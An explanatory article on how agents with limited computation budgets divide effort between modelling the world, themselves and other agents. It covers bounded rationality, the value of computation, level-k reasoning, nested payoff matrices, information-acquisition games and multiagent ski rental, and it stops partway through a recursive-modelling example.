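# Modelling other agents on a computation budget, and what it does to shared resources

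## What does it cost an agent to model itself, other agents and the world?

In computer science and economics, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. To choose well, an agent usually has to make predictions, which take computation. Its computation budget is the limit on the time, memory, processing steps or tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) it can use before it must act.

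A delivery robot with a deadline can cross town by a narrow bridge or a longer ring road. Before setting off, it could forecast the traffic, estimate how much battery charge each route will use, and predict which way a rival company's robot will go, since two robots on the bridge slow each other down. The traffic forecast is a model of the world. The battery estimate is part of a self-model, the agent's prediction of its own future actions, computations or abilities. Whatever the robot computes or stores to predict the rival is a model of another agent. *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality* (Vidal and Durfee, 1995) similarly divides an agent's situation into a physical part, the state of the world, and a mental part, what the agent thinks about itself and the agents around it.

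These predictions share one computation budget, and they also depend on each other. Running the processor drains the battery, so the robot must know roughly how long it will think before it can predict its charge. The rival's route depends on the traffic, and perhaps on where the rival expects this robot to go.

### Rationality under a budget

Traditional economic theory ignored the computation budget. Its "economic man" knew his options, had stable preferences and could calculate which option served them best. The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing him with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. Simon treated limits on calculation as constraints on what an organism can do, just like an animal's top speed. He wrote that some of what theorists call the environment may lie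 "within the skin of the biological organism". Researchers now call this view bounded rationality.

In one simplification, Simon sorted outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and had the agent stop at the first action that secures a satisfactory one. Someone selling a house who will accept $15,000 and hears offers one at a time doesn't need to rank every possible offer. Simon also tried the method on chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. He tried just two positions and called the estimate rough, but the reduction is so large that the roughness hardly matters. A robot built this way would take the first route it expected to leave, say, three minutes to spare.

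An agent must decide how long to search before settling on an option. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), thought Simon's work useful for describing real decision-makers but found no general method in it for designing one. This is now a practical problem for AI agents built on language models. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that such an agent keeps deciding how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding. An operating system kills a program that exceeds its memory limit, but an agent has to reason about its budget in advance because the money may be gone by the time anyone notices an overrun.

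### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), treated each step of a game-playing program's search as something with a value of its own, which the program can estimate before taking the step. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, set out the general theory that grew from this. At every moment the agent has a default action, the one it would take if it stopped thinking now. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action, minus the cost of the delay:

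value of computation = (expected payoff of the action chosen afterwards − expected payoff of the default action) − time cost

The agent runs whichever computation has the highest value, revises its default, and repeats. Once no computation has positive value, it acts.

Suppose the robot measures its payoff in minutes to spare at the deadline. The bridge leaves it 8 minutes if the rival stays away and 2 if the rival is there too. The ring road always leaves 4. With no information about the rival, the robot assumes the rival is equally likely to take either route, so it takes the bridge, which leaves 5 minutes on average. A perfect prediction would let it take the bridge when it is free (8) and the ring road when it is not (4), for an average of 6. That is a gain of one minute, before subtracting the time spent on the prediction. The robot should therefore compute the prediction if that takes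 half a minute, but take the bridge without predicting if it would take two.

A computation can be worth running even when its result lowers an agent's expected payoff. If the prediction is "bridge", the robot's expected payoff drops from 5 to 4. Vidal and Durfee argued that the new action should be compared with the old one in light of the new information. The ring road is then worth 4 and the crowded bridge 2, so the robot gains 2 by switching. In the other half of cases the robot keeps its plan and gains nothing, so the average gain is again one minute.

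*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that when every computation reduces utility by the same fixed amount, an optimal agent performs on average no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by that amount. If each of the robot's computations takes a tenth of a minute, it should average no more than ten. The amount need not stay fixed near a deadline. Vidal and Durfee's formula includes an urgency term that grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

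All this assumes that the agent knows what a computation is worth, but working that out also takes computation. Computer scientists use "metareasoning" to mean reasoning about which reasoning to do. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) models an agent that at each step either thinks or follows its current plan, like a drone that has to counteract gravity while it deliberates. The computation needed to find the best schedule of thinking and acting grows no faster than some power of the computation needed to plan. But the construction behind this result sets up the scheduling problem by running the planner to the end and recording every state it passes through, so the agent has already solved the planning problem before it can decide whether to think about it. Lin could not rule out a construction that takes less computation for planners with special structure. Even then,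 the agent would have to decide how long to spend on scheduling, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

Dividing computing time well is hard even for an agent that knows exactly how its algorithms will perform. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. and knows what each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4, so one extra hour can change the whole allocation. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem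 becomes easy if each further hour on a city always saves less than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they begin with a setup phase that saves nothing.

Choosing computations perfectly can take more computation than it saves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) claims that when the underlying reasoner is good, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, since both reach the same answer but metareasoning takes more computation.

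Approximations that take little computation do better. A common one values each computation as though it were the last before acting. This can make an agent stop thinking too early. If neither a traffic forecast nor a prediction of the rival could change the robot's route alone, but the two together could, the robot will judge both worthless and leave. *Selecting Computations* shows that the rule never makes an agent think for too long, because whenever it recommends more thinking, an optimal agent would think too. Russell and Wefald admitted that the assumption fails in general, yet their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method of searching game trees, while examining significantly fewer positions with the same evaluation function. Designers still weigh the benefits of computation against its drawbacks. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents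 that operate graphical interfaces, applies this principle to reasoning, tool use and checking, all of which add delay.

Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress differently, by optimising the program instead of the individual decision. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well in its environment as any program that its hardware can run. They contrasted this with calculative rationality, the property of eventually returning what would have been the right choice when deliberation began. A chess program can have that property and still take 10^50 times too long to move. For the delivery robot, a bounded-optimal program might be a crude rule, such as taking the ring road if time is short and otherwise predicting the rival once and leaving. On some days another minute of deliberation would have helped, but no program that the robot's processor can run would do better over all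 the days together. The designer searches for that program once, and has to know what sort of days the robot will face.

### Predicting an agent that predicts back

The rival may be choosing its route by predicting this robot's. Game theory deals with such cases. A game specifies the players, the actions each can take, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff matrix is a table of those payoffs. If the rival faces the same roads and deadline, the matrix is as follows, with the robot's payoff first in each cell.

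| | Rival takes bridge | Rival takes ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot takes bridge** | 2, 2 | 8, 4 |
| **Robot takes ring road** | 4, 8 | 4, 4 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the agent expects the others to do. Here the best response to the bridge is the ring road, and vice versa. A Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short) is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one robot takes the bridge and the other takes the ring road. In the third, each robot takes the bridge with probability 2/3, which gives the bridge an expected payoff of 4, the same as the ring road. Nothing in the matrix favours one split over the other, so a robot that knows all three equilibria still does not know which route its rival will take.

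Level-k reasoning is a way to predict what other players will do without assuming equilibrium. In Gill and Rosokha's *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), a level-0 player is strategically unsophisticated, a level-1 player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If a level-0 robot takes the shorter route, the bridge, then a level-1 robot takes the ring road and a level-2 robot takes the bridge.

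The result depends heavily on how level 0 plays. Gill and Rosokha's level-0 player picks at random. Against a random rival, the bridge is worth 5 and the ring road 4, so level 1 now takes the bridge, and the choice at every later level switches too. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a random level 0 in one test condition and a fixed action in the other, and warns against comparing accuracy between the two at the first level.

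Agents at different levels can also act the same way, so their actions alone may not reveal their level. With a fixed default, a level-0 robot and a level-2 robot both end up on the bridge. Gill and Rosokha faced the same problem when they studied 394 students playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One student may always defect because she thinks others choose at random, another because she expects them always to defect. Gill and Rosokha therefore used the students' stated beliefs as well as their strategies to infer their levels.

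An agent's order of theory of mind is the number of layers of "she thinks that I think" it represents, which is slightly different from its level. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an order-0 agent as one that treats its partner as part of the environment, an order-1 agent as one that assumes its partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent as one that assumes its partner is order 1. For example, an order-1 robot predicts where its rival will go, while an order-2 robot predicts where its rival thinks the robot itself will go. The paper gives the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side because each has reasoned one layer deep. Orders and levels usually rise together, but an order-0 agent may optimise carefully against what it treats as its environment, while a level-0 player need not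 optimise at all.

### Why models of others are expensive

Nested models of other agents are large, and computing with them takes resources. If computing took no resources, it seems intuitive that an agent with fuller models of others would always do better, as *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* observes. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, uses the term recursive reasoning for methods that represent nested beliefs explicitly and work through other agents' reasoning to predict them. In the version Gmytrasiewicz (1995) describes, an agent writes down its own payoff matrix, then the matrices it thinks the others face, then the matrices it thinks they attribute to the agents around them.

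With m other agents and d layers, the full tree of matrices has

1 + m + m^2 + ... + m^(d-1)

nodes, because every agent in the tree has m others to model. Each matrix needs one entry for every combination of actions, which for k agents with n actions each comes to n^k. The table works this out for robots that choose among three routes.

| Rival robots (m) | Layers (d) | Matrices in the tree | Entries per matrix | Total entries |
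|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3^2 = 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 | 3^4 = 81 | 1,053 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 | 3^4 = 81 | 3,240 |

Two more rivals multiply the work by 39. Another layer then roughly triples it.

Vidal and Durfee encountered these numbers in a simulated chase, in which four predators try to surround a prey on a grid. Each predator has three others to model, so trees with one, two, three and four layers have 1, 4, 13 and 40 nodes. Each predator has five possible moves and the prey has four, so each matrix has 2,500 entries. A full four-layer tree therefore holds 100,000 entries. To choose a single step, the predator has to work out where everyone would end up for each entry and how good that would be.

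The growth also occurs without matrices. In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), simulated pilots estimate their payoffs by random sampling. When three pilots all reason at level 3, this takes 21 runs of the sampling procedure, seven for each pilot's tree. The number of runs is polynomial in the number of players and exponential in the number of levels.

A traffic forecast doesn't involve such a tree, as long as the traffic does not respond to what the robot predicts. The forecast may be hard, but the robot makes it only once. An agent can also avoid building the full tree of others' models by expanding only the branches likely to change its decision, or by stopping after a layer or two.

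### Two senses of shared computation

An agent can save effort by using one computation for several purposes. The robot uses its traffic forecast to estimate travel time, estimate battery use and predict what the rival will do. In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, a simulated pilot comparing several manoeuvres draws one set of samples for everything the choice of manoeuvre cannot affect, and uses it for every candidate. This reduces sampling and makes the comparison steadier, since an unlucky draw affects all the candidates alike. But reuse also spreads errors, so a wrong traffic forecast spoils all three of the robot's predictions.

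"Shared computation" can also mean one pool of computation that serves several agents. Computing grids, which Foster describes as coordinated resource sharing across institutional boundaries, are an older example. Like the bridge, such a pool is a shared resource with limited capacity. If both robots send their route queries to one server, each may have to wait for the other. A prediction that takes half a minute on an idle server, and is worth running there, may take two minutes on a busy one, in which case the robot does better to leave without it.

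## How should an agent divide its effort between the world, itself and others?

In principle, an agent should spend each minute on whichever prediction has the highest value of computation. It doesn't have enough computation to work that out perfectly, so it needs some idea beforehand of which predictions tend to be worth the effort. Much depends on how far the agent can reuse what it has already worked out about the world, or about itself, to predict others.

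### What a model is a model of

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts what an agent will observe, given any sequence of actions it might take. For the delivery robot, this covers how long it would take to travel any street at any hour. An agent model predicts which actions an agent will take, given any sequence of observations, such as how the robot would react to any jam it might meet. A joint model predicts the sequence of actions and observations that the agent and environment will actually produce together, so it covers only the trips the robot will really make.

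Baltieri and colleagues measure the size of a model by the number of states it has to tell apart. Two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about the future. Which histories an agent can group together depends on what it is predicting, so its models of the world, itself and others can differ greatly in size.

Their example is an environment with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and the other holds it fixed. After each action the agent gets a reading of the bit that is right, say, 80% of the time. After a reset and one reading of 1, the agent should be 80% sure that the bit is 1. If it holds the bit and reads 1 again, it should be 94% sure, and after a third such reading 98.5%. Every further reading can produce a new degree of confidence and therefore a new prediction, so an accurate environment model needs infinitely many states.

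Now suppose a simple controller chooses the actions. It resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and resets it again. Five states are then enough for the joint model. An environment model restricted to the actions this controller takes needs six: five ordinary states and one that marks an action as never occurring. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the restricted environment model, which has at most one more state than the joint model.

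An agent that can predict its own behaviour can therefore leave parts of the world out of its model. If the robot never uses the tunnel, it need not forecast the traffic there. This saving is hard to use while planning, though, because to choose between the bridge and the ring road, the robot has to predict what would happen on both, including the one it won't take. A restricted model suits an agent with fixed habits, but it can't predict what would happen if the agent changed them.

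The framework also counts states but does not measure the computation needed to learn or use them. Baltieri and colleagues leave applying the framework to other agents for future work. Deciding how detailed a model of another agent should be requires measuring how much computation the detail takes and how much it improves the prediction.

### Tracking what another agent knows

Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, supply both. "Mindreading" is psychologists' word for predicting others by representing their mental states. In the simulated task, an observer predicts which of several boxes an actor will open to find a valuable item:

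1. The item goes into a random box B. The actor sees this with some probability, written Pr(A).
2. With probability Pr(D), the item then moves to a randomly drawn box, which may be the same one. The actor never sees this step. The item's final location is S.
3. The actor opens a box. If it saw the item go in, it chooses that box about 90% of the time. Otherwise it chooses at random.

The observer sees everything, including where the item ends up, but has limited capacity for storing what it has seen about the actor. It therefore compresses three facts into a summary Z: whether the actor saw the first placement, whether the item was drawn again, and which box came first. Quillien and Taylor-Davies use the information bottleneck method to find the Z that most improves the prediction of the actor's choice, given that the observer already knows S, while carrying no more than C units of information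 about the three facts.

This calculation does not count knowledge of S toward the observer's budget C, which covers only what the model of the actor adds. Quillien and Taylor-Davies justify this by pointing out that the observer would track the item anyway, perhaps because it wants the item for itself.

They found that observers with low capacity often do best by recording only whether the actor knows where the item is, and not which box the actor thinks it is in. Such an observer labels the actor "knows" or "ignorant". If the actor knows, the observer predicts that the actor will go where the observer's own model of the world places the item. If not, it predicts that the actor may go anywhere. They call this strategy factive, because it relates the actor only to true facts. The alternative is to represent the content of the actor's belief, true or false.

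In one of their settings, with three boxes, Pr(A) = 0.2 and Pr(D) = 0.05, noting whether the actor knows takes 0.70 bits per round on average, while noting which box the actor believes in, whenever it has a belief, takes 1.04. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The extra third of a bit improves the prediction only when the actor saw the first placement and the item was then drawn again, which happens in 1% of rounds.

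Quillien and Taylor-Davies compared observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1 in this setting. The observer with zero capacity always favours the item's real location, because actors go there more often than to any other box.

| What happened | What the actor usually does | Prediction at capacity 0.5 | Prediction at capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor saw the placement; item stayed | Opens the item's box | Item's box | Item's box, more confidently |
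| Actor saw the placement; item moved to another box | Opens the original box | Almost no preference | Original box |
| Actor saw the placement; item left its box and came back | Opens the item's box | Almost no preference | Item's box |
| Actor saw nothing | Chooses at random | Almost no preference | No preference |

The strangest result is in the third row, where the actor's belief is true only by luck. The observer with capacity 0.5 has already classed the actor as ignorant, and it predicts worse here than the observer with no capacity, whose crude bias towards the item happens to be right. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques also fail in this situation, although they succeed in closely matched ones where the individual they are watching really knows where the item is. This is good evidence for the account, because it is not obvious why a true belief should be hard to predict from. The model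 fits young children less well. They tend to predict that someone with a false belief will look where the item really is, and the model's bias in that direction is probably too small to explain this.

When unseen moves are rare, even observers with more capacity note knowledge by default and store the content of a belief only when the item has been drawn again. In the setting above, this takes 0.80 bits and predicts as well as the full 1.04-bit record. Human adults may do something similar, since they judge what someone knows at least as fast as what someone believes. If they always worked out the belief first and then checked it against reality, judging knowledge should take longer.

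The factive strategy does badly where actors often hold false beliefs, which happens when they usually see the first placement and the item often moves afterwards. The delivery robot could safely note "the rival knows about the roadworks" if both companies receive the same traffic bulletins. But if the bridge closes after the rival's last update, that note doesn't help the robot predict that the rival will drive to the bridge and have to turn back. For that, the robot needs to represent the rival's belief that the bridge is open.

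The result also depends on the assumption that modelling the world uses none of the observer's limited capacity. In the paper's supplement, Quillien and Taylor-Davies counted tracking the item's location against that capacity too, and the factive strategy disappeared. Low-capacity observers then made the same predictions as the ideal observer, only less confidently, and false beliefs were no harder for them than knowledge. So an agent should use the factive strategy when it already needs a good model of the facts for its own purposes, but it gains nothing from the strategy if it would have to learn those facts just to predict someone else.

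The main model also leaves out the computation needed to decode the summary into a prediction. A preliminary analysis in the supplement measured this by how far the summary shifts the observer's expectations, and found that representing beliefs takes more computation here too. Including it would probably strengthen the case for the shortcut. A more serious omission for an agent with rivals is that the actor ignores the observer. The actor has one known goal, and nothing the observer predicts or does can change where it looks. As with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, the search for the observer's best strategy happens before the task, through evolution, learning or design.

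### Using one's own decisions to predict others

An agent can reuse its decision process as well as its knowledge of the world. In Raileanu, Denton and colleagues' *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent asks what its own goal would have been if it had acted as the other player did. Its policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, is a neural network with three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal, and its guess about the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent takes these steps:

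1. It watches the other player move.
2. It runs its own network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped.
3. It compares the network's prediction with the move it saw.
4. It adjusts its guess about the other's goal to make that move more likely, usually ten times per turn.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three small grid games. In one, two players each have a secret colour and collect coins of three colours. They share a reward that rises with the square of the number of coins in each player's colour and falls with the square of the number in the third colour. Agents that used their own policy to infer the partner's colour beat every alternative except one that was told the colour. Two of the alternatives learned to predict the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but couldn't tell which coins raised the reward and which lowered it. In a competitive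 game over scarce ingredients, agents using the method won about 75–80% of the time against agents without it.

Extra inference brought diminishing returns in these experiments. In the coin game, going from one adjustment per turn to five improved performance by 6.9%, while going from ten to twenty improved it by less than 0.45%. An agent on a tight computation budget should therefore do some inference about its partner and stop early. The method saves memory because it needs no additional parameters to model the other player, but the repeated adjustments made training slower than with the alternatives.

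The advantage shrank in a game where one player must hold a door open while the other walks through. An agent can use its own policy to interpret only the roles it has learned to play, so each agent had to master both roles first. Raileanu and colleagues acknowledged the broader assumption that the other player is "just like the self", and planned to study cases where it doesn't hold.

When that assumption fails, the method can mistake a difference in ability for a difference in goals, because it can explain an unexpected move only by adjusting its estimate of the other player's goal. Suppose the delivery robot takes the ring road only for addresses in the north. If a rival that is too heavy for the bridge takes the ring road, the robot will wrongly infer that the rival is delivering to the north, and it will repeat the mistake on every trip.

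*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) measured how accurately an observer predicts actors with smaller computation budgets than its own. The observer learned from actors with the same decision system as its own, which could draw up to 250 samples per decision. It then predicted the targets of actors limited to 150, 50, 25 or 5 samples. It still predicted them well, but less accurately the further the actors' limit fell below its own. Small differences in computation budget may therefore do little harm to predictions, at least in a task where stronger and weaker actors pursue the same kinds of targets.

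*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that recent methods mainly train a dedicated part of the network to represent other agents, often by having it compress their behaviour and then reconstruct it. The paper finds that agents with memory can learn to model their partners during ordinary training, but only when doing so matters to the task. So a designer may not always have to reserve part of the computation budget for modelling others.

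Self-modelling might also make an agent easier for others to predict. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) proposes that a network trained to predict its own internal states learns to make those states simpler and more regular. The effort an agent spends on a self-model could then save its teammates some of the effort of modelling it, but a competitor might prefer to stay hard to predict.

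### When agents want to know what others know

So far the agent has been watching others from outside. Economists have studied groups in which everyone's best action depends on what everyone else does, and in which each agent chooses how much to learn before acting. The standard model is a "beauty contest" that Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed in 2002. Imagine many delivery companies setting their prices. Each wants to be near a target

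target = (1 − r) × s + r × (average price)

where s is the price that demand justifies, which nobody observes directly, and r is the coordination motive, a number below 1. At r = 0 a company cares only about demand. At r = 0.5 it cares equally about demand and about the other companies' prices. A negative r means that companies want to move away from each other.

Suppose every company sees the same public forecast of s and also has a private forecast of its own. The public forecast has precision a and each private one has precision b, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Nobody has any other information. If every company puts weight w on the public forecast and 1 − w on its private one, the private errors cancel out in the average price, which becomes w × (public forecast) + (1 − w) × s. The target is then

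target = r × w × (public forecast) + (1 − r × w) × s

A company's best estimate of s puts weight b/(a + b) on its private forecast. Its price should therefore put weight (1 − r × w) × b/(a + b) on that forecast. In equilibrium this has to equal 1 − w, and solving for w gives

w = a / (a + b(1 − r))

If both forecasts are equally precise, the public one gets a weight of 1/3 at r = −1, 1/2 at r = 0 and 2/3 at r = 0.5. The public forecast predicts demand no better than the private one, but it also shows a company what the others have seen. A company with a coordination motive can therefore predict the others without modelling them one by one, by giving more weight to the public forecast.

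This makes the average price a less accurate estimate of s. With both precisions equal to 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 increases the average price's expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.44. Private errors cancel out across companies, while an error in the public forecast pushes every price in the same direction.

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008), in *Knowing What Others Know*, added an earlier stage in which agents choose which signals to acquire. They proved that as others acquire more information, the value of information to an agent rises if r is positive, falls if r is negative, and stays the same if r is zero.

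The reason is that informed companies move their prices with demand. Suppose r = 0.5 and s is measured from what everyone expected beforehand. If no other company knows anything about s, the average price doesn't change and the target moves half as far as s does. If all the others know s exactly, the average price follows s and so does the target. A company that doesn't know s then makes an error twice as large, and a squared error four times as large, so learning s is worth four times as much. At r = −1 the effect is reversed, and learning s is worth only a quarter as much once everyone else knows it.

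An agent that researches the world also learns about other agents, provided that they have done their own research. This holds for public information, and also when every signal is private and the errors are independent. The right amount of effort to put into researching the world therefore depends on how much effort the agent expects others to put in.

Such dependence can produce several equilibria. Hellwig and Veldkamp give the example of a newspaper whose readers each choose which pages to read. Every page helps a reader predict the world, but only the pages that everyone else reads also help predict the other readers. When r is positive, it can therefore be worth reading exactly as many pages as everyone else, whatever that number is.

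Their formula gives the range of equilibria in any particular case. Let r = 0.5, let all signals be public, and let φ be the total precision that everyone acquires. The last unit acquired is worth 4/(1 + φ)^2, because everyone else has it too. One more unit, which nobody else would have, is worth 1/(1 + φ)^2. If acquiring a unit lowers a reader's payoff by 0.25, no reader wants less precision when φ is at most 3, and none wants more when φ is at least 1, so every level from 1 to 3 is an equilibrium. If the signals are private instead, the two values are the same, and the only equilibrium is φ = 2.

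Different groups of readers can also settle on different pages. One group might study fuel prices and another the weather, and in either group a reader who switched alone would lose. Adding a little private noise still leaves more than one equilibrium, although the range of equilibria shrinks as errors become less correlated. To get a single equilibrium, Hellwig and Veldkamp had to assume that each agent's errors are independent of everyone else's and that agents can acquire precision in any amount. They called this a strong restriction. Independent errors would be an odd assumption for agents that read the same websites or run the same forecasting program.

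The same logic can apply to when agents update their information. Hellwig and Veldkamp also studied firms that pay a fixed cost for each update, and found that firms wanting to match each other's prices may all choose to update on the same date, so prices stay fixed between updates and then change together.

The economists David Myatt and Chris Wallace modelled the choice as one of attention in 2012. Their sources differ in accuracy (how well a source tracks the world) and clarity (how easily readers can understand it). Paying more attention reduces a reader's own misunderstanding but cannot remove an error in the source. In equilibrium, agents attend to the clearest sources, even when these are not very accurate, and they use fewer sources as their motive to coordinate grows. Clear sources help agents coordinate because readers come away with similar impressions.

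The bridge is closer to the negative-r case, since the robot would rather be where its rival isn't. When r is negative and information is public, Hellwig and Veldkamp find no equilibrium in which everyone makes the same definite choice of what to learn. Each agent gains by looking at something the others have ignored. Companies that compete for road space therefore have a reason to use different traffic forecasts, regardless of which forecast is best.

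### Predicting oneself and others under errors

None of these models covers the case where an agent mispredicts itself. In *On Multiagent Online Problems with Predictions*, Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2026) give each agent a self-predictor for its own future and an others-predictor for everyone else's behaviour, and study what the agent can guarantee when either predictor fails.

The setting is a group version of the ski-rental problem, a standard puzzle about whether to rent or buy something without knowing how long one will need it. Several agents need a resource every day. Each can rent it for $1 a day, or the group can buy a licence for B dollars that makes it free for everyone still active. Every day each agent may pledge money towards the licence. If the pledges reach B, the group buys it; otherwise the pledges lapse and everyone rents. The self-predictor estimates how many days the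 agent will stay active, and the others-predictor estimates the total that the others will pledge each day.

Istrate and colleagues judge a strategy by its competitive ratio, the agent's cost divided by the lowest cost it could have achieved with perfect foresight. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The table shows the best ratio an agent can guarantee, with an example for B = 100.

| Self-predictor | Others-predictor | Best guaranteed ratio | With B = 100 |
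|---|---|---|---|
| None or as wrong as possible | None or as wrong as possible | B + 1 | 101 |
| Perfect | None or as wrong as possible | B + 1 | 101 |
| None or as wrong as possible | Perfect | Depends on the others' pledges | 1.99 if the others never pledge |
| Perfect | Perfect | 1 | 1 |

Without usable predictions, the best strategy is to rent on the first day and pledge the full price on the second. In the worst case, the others pledged $99 on the first day, so the agent could have had the licence for $1. Instead it pays $1 in rent and $100 for the licence, a ratio of 101 to 1. Waiting longer is even riskier, because the agent may stay active for years and the others may never pledge again.

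Perfect knowledge of its own future doesn't improve the agent's guarantee, because it can still miss the one cheap day, but it does help in particular cases. In the longer version of the paper, Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2025) show that an agent certain to leave after T days can guarantee a ratio of T if T is no more than B. For example, if B is at least five, an agent that knows it will stay five days can just rent and pay at most five times the minimum.

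By this measure, the others-predictor helps much more than the self-predictor. If the agent has no predictors and can add only one, predicting others may lower its guaranteed ratio from 101 to 1.99, while predicting itself leaves it at 101. Once the agent can predict others perfectly, adding a perfect self-predictor lowers the ratio from 1.99 to 1. These ratios assume the worst case, where the others' pledges may follow whatever pattern hurts the agent most. With ordinary colleagues who have steady habits, the difference between the two predictors would probably be smaller.

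Trusting the self-predictor completely is dangerous even when the others-predictor is perfect. Suppose the others never pledge, and the agent predicts that it will stay for three days, so it rents. If it stays for 10,000 days, it pays $10,000 for something it could have bought for $100, and the ratio grows without limit as the stay gets longer.

The 2025 version therefore includes a strategy with an adjustable setting λ between 0 and 1, where a lower λ means more trust in the self-predictor. If c is the best ratio the agent could guarantee without a self-predictor, the strategy's ratio never exceeds

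λ − 1 + c/λ

however wrong the self-prediction is. In the example where the others never pledge, c is 1.99, and the ratio is at most 1 + λ if the self-prediction is right. Setting λ to 0.5 guarantees 1.5 when the prediction is right and 3.48 when it is wrong. Setting it to 0.2 improves the first figure to 1.2 and worsens the second to 9.15. An agent should choose a low λ only if it has good reason to trust its forecast of its own future.

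Errors in the others-predictor are harder to handle. The 2026 version adds a trust setting for that predictor and achieves the best ratio in all four extreme cases. But Istrate and colleagues call the lack of a theory for moderate errors the main limitation of their results. Part of the difficulty is measuring such errors. An agent that pledges exactly what it thinks is missing will fall short if it overestimates the others by $1 on the day that matters, while an error of $90 on another day may change nothing.

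Istrate and colleagues also ran simulations with B = 100, random pledges from the others and random errors in the self-prediction. The average ratios were similar to those for the ordinary single-agent problem, and they judged them acceptable against a baseline of 101. That baseline is a worst case, so an average over random cases should beat it easily. The simulations show that the strategy tolerates random behaviour by others, which is easier than tolerating others who respond to the agent.

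In both versions the agent treats the others-predictor as a black box and does not work out what it would be rational for the others to do. A companion paper, *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (2024), addresses that question by deriving the equilibria that arise when agents predict each other perfectly but cannot predict how long they themselves will stay. Neither approach counts the computation needed to make the predictions. In practice, a predictor accurate enough to bring the ratio down from 101 would use part of the computation budget, and the more closely the others' pledges depend on their own predictions, the more it would have to compute.

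## Which models of others are worth working out?

In the ski-rental problem, the predictor of other agents' actions was a black box. In practice, an agent may have to predict those actions itself, by working out what the other agents know and want and then what each would do. Most of this work won't change the agent's own action, so the agent saves effort if it can tell beforehand which models of others will change it.

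### Nested payoff matrices

The Recursive Modeling Method, which researchers first developed to coordinate robots in a nuclear reactor, uses the tree of payoff matrices described earlier. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, let the agent consider one or more possible models of each other agent, with a probability for each. There are three kinds of model:

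- An intentional model treats the other agent as rational. It contains that agent's payoff matrix and its models of the agents around it, so the nesting continues.
- A sub-intentional model predicts behaviour without assuming rationality. If the object ahead may be a piece of furniture, the model predicts that it will stay where it is.
- A no-information model gives every action the same probability. It ends a branch of the tree where the agent's knowledge runs out.

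The word "intentional" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims to it. The 2020 review *Recursively modeling other agents for decision making* counts this idea among the foundations of recursive modelling.

The agent solves the tree from the bottom up. At each leaf it starts with a uniform guess, works out the best response to that guess, and passes the resulting strategy (a probability for each action) to the matrix above. At the root it chooses its own action.

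In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's example, two robotic vehicles, a scout and its partner, explore a hazardous site. An observation from a low point is worth 2 and one from a high point is worth 4. Both vehicles benefit from whatever either observes, but a second observation from the same point adds nothing. Travelling to the low point subtracts 1 from the scout's payoff, and travelling to the high point subtracts 2.

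| | Partner goes low | Partner goes high | Partner stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scout goes low** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Scout goes high** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Scout stays put** | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The partner would pay 2 to reach the low point and only 1 to reach the high point, but trees may block its view of the high point. The scout thinks there is a 10% chance that the partner can see through them. It reasons as follows:

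1. It doesn't know how the partner models it, so it assumes that the partner considers all the scout's actions equally likely.
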